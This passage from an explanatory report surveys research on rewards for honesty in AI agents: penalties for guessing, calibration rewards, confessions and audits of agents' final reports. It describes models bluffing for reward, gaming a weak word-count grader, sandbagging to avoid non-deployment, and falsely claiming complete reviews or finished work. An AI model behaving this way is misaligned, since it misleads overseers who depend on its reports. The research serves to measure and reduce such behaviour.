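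One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its prompt had encouraged it to offend, so it is a hard case and a poor guide to how an ordinary coding agent would respond. All the agents ran on Grok models, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose because Grok agents had been the most violent in the earlier town. In four of five pairs of runs, the run with the record had fewer crimes, but a result at least that favourable would occur about 19 per cent of the time if the record had no effect.

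Across 18 runs, the system blocked all 341 attempted crimes before they took effect. The number of attempts shows that blocking did not stop the agents from trying.

The coordinator in the refund case could use both approaches. If agent A's logs show that it skipped the tests, the coordinator can suspend A and delete the patch so that other agents don't copy it. It can also add a notice of the suspension to later job descriptions. Unlike the suspension and deletion, the notice helps only if it changes agents' choices. The coordinator could check whether it does by including the notice in a random half of jobs and comparing how often agents skip the tests with and without it.

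## Training models with rewards for admitting doubt and error

A training reward changes the model itself, unlike a notice about a suspended teammate. A developer has the model answer the same question several times, a program scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times. Two answers are lucky guesses that score 1, and the other six are "I don't know" and score 0. The adjustment then makes guessing more likely. Unlike a promised payment, the score has this effect whether or not the model is told about it or has any desire for it.

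### Why ordinary scoring teaches guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers have taught models to guess by rewarding only right answers. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing is the better policy however unsure the model is.

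Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. An agent that admits it can't fix the refund fault would score the same there as one that submits a broken patch. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to choose training that encourages guessing.

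Scoring better explains why models keep guessing than why they start. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model will make some false statements after the first stage of training, in which it only learns to imitate text, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They don't measure how much of the guessing in finished models comes from the later scoring.

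### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The rule is the same as for agent A deciding whether to take a job with a penalty for failure, except that the examiner chooses the threshold first and calculates the penalty from it. When *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). Setting *t* to zero gives ordinary scoring, under which any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

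Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in each question's instructions. Stating it may not change much by itself, since the models Wang and colleagues tested kept answering almost every question as the stated penalty rose. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) puts the penalty into the training reward instead. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50 and 99 per cent.

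The formula doesn't show that excessive caution can stall training. If all eight of the model's answers to a question are "I don't know", each scores 0, none is above average, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The model may then keep abstaining from questions it could answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of such collapses and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

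Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study when a reward of this general kind leads to honesty and when it leads to bluffing. In one of their tasks, a model reviews a program. It can call the program buggy and give an input that makes it fail, which a test can confirm. It can also call the program correct, but no test can confirm that, so the model earns the reward for this verdict without a check. Calling a buggy program correct is therefore a bluff that always earns the reward.

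Suppose a model earns a reward of *b* for answering "correct" and *r* for a working counterexample, and its counterexamples work with probability *p*. Looking for the bug earns *p* × *r* on average, so the model should stay honest if that is more than *b*. One small coding model found a working counterexample in 73.5 per cent of its attempts, so the reward for a counterexample would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven set-ups. In one, the model earned a guaranteed reward for saying "I don't know" to a school mathematics problem, and the risk was that it would stop answering. No run above the threshold collapsed in any of the seven set-ups.

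Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on how the reward was given. In a logic task with the same structure, one reward was given only for valid work and the other at random, at a rate that matched the model's initial success rate. At 5 per cent below the threshold, all four runs with the reward for valid work recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent honesty, while all four with the random reward collapsed. The reward for valid work improved the model's work until honesty earned more than bluffing, which the random reward could not do. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, so expected reward at the start is not enough to predict what a training reward will do.

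Larger rewards for honesty are not always better. When looking for a bug earned three times as much reward on average as bluffing, two coding models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

In the easier version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple detector to the model's internal activity before training. The detector could still identify the true answer after the model had learned to bluff, so the collapsed model still contained that information. This is closer to a strategic misreport than an honest mistake, although the model needn't have calculated that bluffing would earn more reward.

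### Rewarding accuracy and honest confidence together

A threshold gives the coordinator only an answer or a refusal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state a confidence with every answer. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty.

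Suppose the model's chance of being right is *p* and it says so. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *p*)² and a wrong one earns −*p*². The expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *p*² = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

If a patch has probability *p* of working and the agent reports a different confidence *q*, the expected reward falls from *p*² to *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For a patch with a 0.6 chance of working, the expected reward is 0.36 if the agent reports that chance honestly and 0.27 if it claims 0.9. If the agent improves the patch to a 0.7 chance and reports 0.7, the expected reward rises to 0.49.

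An agent that submits an empty patch and predicts that it will fail gets the maximum reward under the Brier score alone, but 0 under the combined reward. If it instead submits a patch with a 0.75 chance of success and reports that chance honestly, it gets about 0.56 on average under the combined reward. However, the combined reward gives less encouragement to improve on hard problems. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone adds 0.1 in both cases.

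The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score is proper too, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier penalty at the same weight, a model with less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right would earn more on average by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence than by giving its best answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

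Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on either factual questions or mathematics. The factual questions came with eight paragraphs of text, and in two thirds of cases they had removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the models on both similar and different kinds of questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual success.

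| Training | Familiar questions: accuracy | Calibration error | Unfamiliar questions: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tests for the factual model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Factual, correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Factual, RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| None (tests for the mathematics model) | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
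| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on familiar questions and greatly improved calibration. On unfamiliar questions, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than it was before training. RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on these questions, but the remaining 21 to 25 points is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question.

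RLCR also made the factual model's confidence a better guide to which of its answers were right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 69 per cent of the time on familiar questions and 68 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The model trained for correctness alone did no better than chance.

The reward seems to have caused most of the improvement. RLCR models also write an analysis of their doubts before stating a confidence, but asking the ordinary model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on familiar questions only from 37 points to 34. Leaving the analysis out of the RLCR model's prompt raised its error from 3 points to 9, still far below the ordinary model's 34.

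Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, provide further evidence that the skill transfers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with proper scoring rules. On obscure factual questions, its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of them correctly.

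Agents that use tools need this training at least as much as models without them. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search makes agents overconfident, and trains them with a reward that combines accuracy and calibration. Hathidara compared six forms of calibration reward on a small agent doing household tasks in a text game, but had too few training runs to tell which was best.

### How often current models guess

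*AA-Omniscience*, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced with 6,000 questions, tests factual knowledge and penalises guessing. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and a refusal scores zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50 per cent confident. The testing firm's current page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also gives a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including refusals and partial answers.

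Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put this rate at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. So some leading models still guess on about half of the questions they can't answer correctly, while others rarely do.

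These figures do not isolate the effect of any one training method, because the models differ in many other ways. Even the effort setting may matter, since Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4 per cent on medium effort and 11 per cent on high. The very small model LFM3-1.7B scores 8 per cent, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

A low rate also doesn't guarantee few errors. A model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest is wrong on 10 per cent of all questions. One that answers 20 per cent correctly and gives wrong answers to only 15 per cent of the rest is wrong on 12 per cent.

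### A separate reward for confessing

An agent's confidence is its estimate of whether the work will succeed. The coordinator also wants to know what the agent did, such as whether it ran the tests. If a single reward covers both the work and the report, admitting a fault lowers that reward. Suppose a grader gives agent A a reward of 1 for a patch that appears to have passed its tests, and 0 if A admits that it never ran them. Training on this reward makes A less likely to admit that it skipped the tests.

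OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After giving its main answer, the model is prompted to write a second report, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A can therefore keep its reward for the patch and earn another for admitting that it skipped the tests.

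This removes the penalty for admitting a fault, but a model that can fool the grader of its work might also fool the grader of its confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to score well on the confession. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a coding task and a 50 per cent chance of passing by a trick, so training favours the trick. In the confession, a denial might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can easily admit the trick and point to the code that proves it. If the grader accepts such admissions more than half the time, training favours honesty.

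In an experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained a model with a deliberately weak grader for both its answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with an exact number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. The grader became worse at spotting failures, but the confessions became more honest, and eventually the model admitted nearly all its failures.

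The argument is weaker for models that can predict which denials a grader will believe. A model might also admit a small fault and say it was the only one. To check that, the grader would have to examine all of the work, which confessions were supposed to make unnecessary.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke it to cheat, disobey instructions or make false statements. On average, the chance that it failed to comply and did not confess was 4.4 per cent. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misconduct that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, 22 per cent of its misconduct would have gone unconfessed.

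OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The method therefore seems to work better on deliberate shortcuts than on honest mistakes, such as an agent misreading an error log without realizing it.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, where confessions appeared to get worse. In this test, the model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the failures, it admitted to giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold, which is the information that matters most to a principal that sets permissions by test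 scores.

Confessions do not prevent misconduct. Since the main answer keeps its reward, training can keep strengthening a shortcut even if the model admits to it every time. The rewards are separate, but the same weights produce both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training for honesty could therefore affect ordinary work. Its method puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights, which the developer switches off while the model does its main task.

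### Reports on finished work

Most users see only an agent's final message, not a separate confession. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked final messages against records of the agents' actions. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

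Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user in one of these ways ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks were long and the researchers designed them to bring out this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

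To reduce false claims by its o3 model, OpenAI had earlier trained it on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews were misleading. This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the training had no effect, because there was no version without it for comparison. A tedious review is also different from an impossible task. The study didn't test confessions either, since the models wrote only an ordinary report.

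Smyth and colleagues suspect that graders reward reports that look complete, though they didn't test this. Their data show how a reward could unintentionally penalise candour. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, and agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8 per cent. The candid agents probably missed more because they had often read less, and because many of them were working on a set of proofs whose defects were hard to find. A reward for defects found would still have given the honest reports the lowest scores. To reward honesty, a grader would have to compare the report with the record of the agent's actions.

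Some false reports are harder to catch, even with the record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false claims by coding agents and found that 69.3 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the requested change never arrived. Each step was real, and the agent may have believed it had finished.

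Rewards for other goals may also weaken reporting. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents trained with rewards for their whole group's performance. As training went on, the agents still recognised unsafe situations and refused to take part, but in two of three scenarios they reported these situations to humans less often. This may be because the training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the group, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

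### When the report affects who is chosen

None of these studies trained a model to report honestly and then gave it something to gain from being chosen. A direct test would put a model trained with RLCR into the web-search experiment by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, where telling agents they would benefit from being selected led most of them to exaggerate. The model might keep reporting honestly, or it might treat the task as a different one because of the new incentive. If developers also rewarded selection during training, the analysis by Lovén, Do and colleagues suggests that the reports would gradually become inflated.

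The closest evidence comes from Bottman and Oblomkov, who first trained a model with a generous reward for honesty, then cut the reward to 8 per cent below the original threshold. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67 per cent honest. When they trained the same starting model at the lower reward throughout, its honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and never recovered beyond 47 per cent. Trained honesty can therefore survive some reduction in its reward, partly because the first stage also improves the model's skill. But bluffing in this experiment earned a fixed reward and did not win the model a job.

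Selecting the highest-rated option can spoil calibration even if no agent exaggerates. Suppose a model rates candidate patches for the coordinator. For half of all faults, every candidate works and is rated at 90 per cent. For the other half, no candidate works, but each independently has a one-in-nine chance of being rated at 90 per cent by mistake and is otherwise rated at zero. If there is one candidate for each fault, 90 per cent of the patches rated at 90 per cent work, so the ratings are perfectly calibrated. Suppose instead that there are ten candidates for each fault and the coordinator picks the highest-rated one. For 69 per cent of the faults with no working patch, at least one candidate is rated at 90 per cent, so only 59 per cent of the chosen patches with that rating work.

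*StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured this effect with models that rated other models' answers. In all 126 runs, the gap between stated confidence and actual success grew with the number of candidate answers. Recalibrating the ratings on the answers the system selected, instead of all the answers it received, reduced the gap without retraining.
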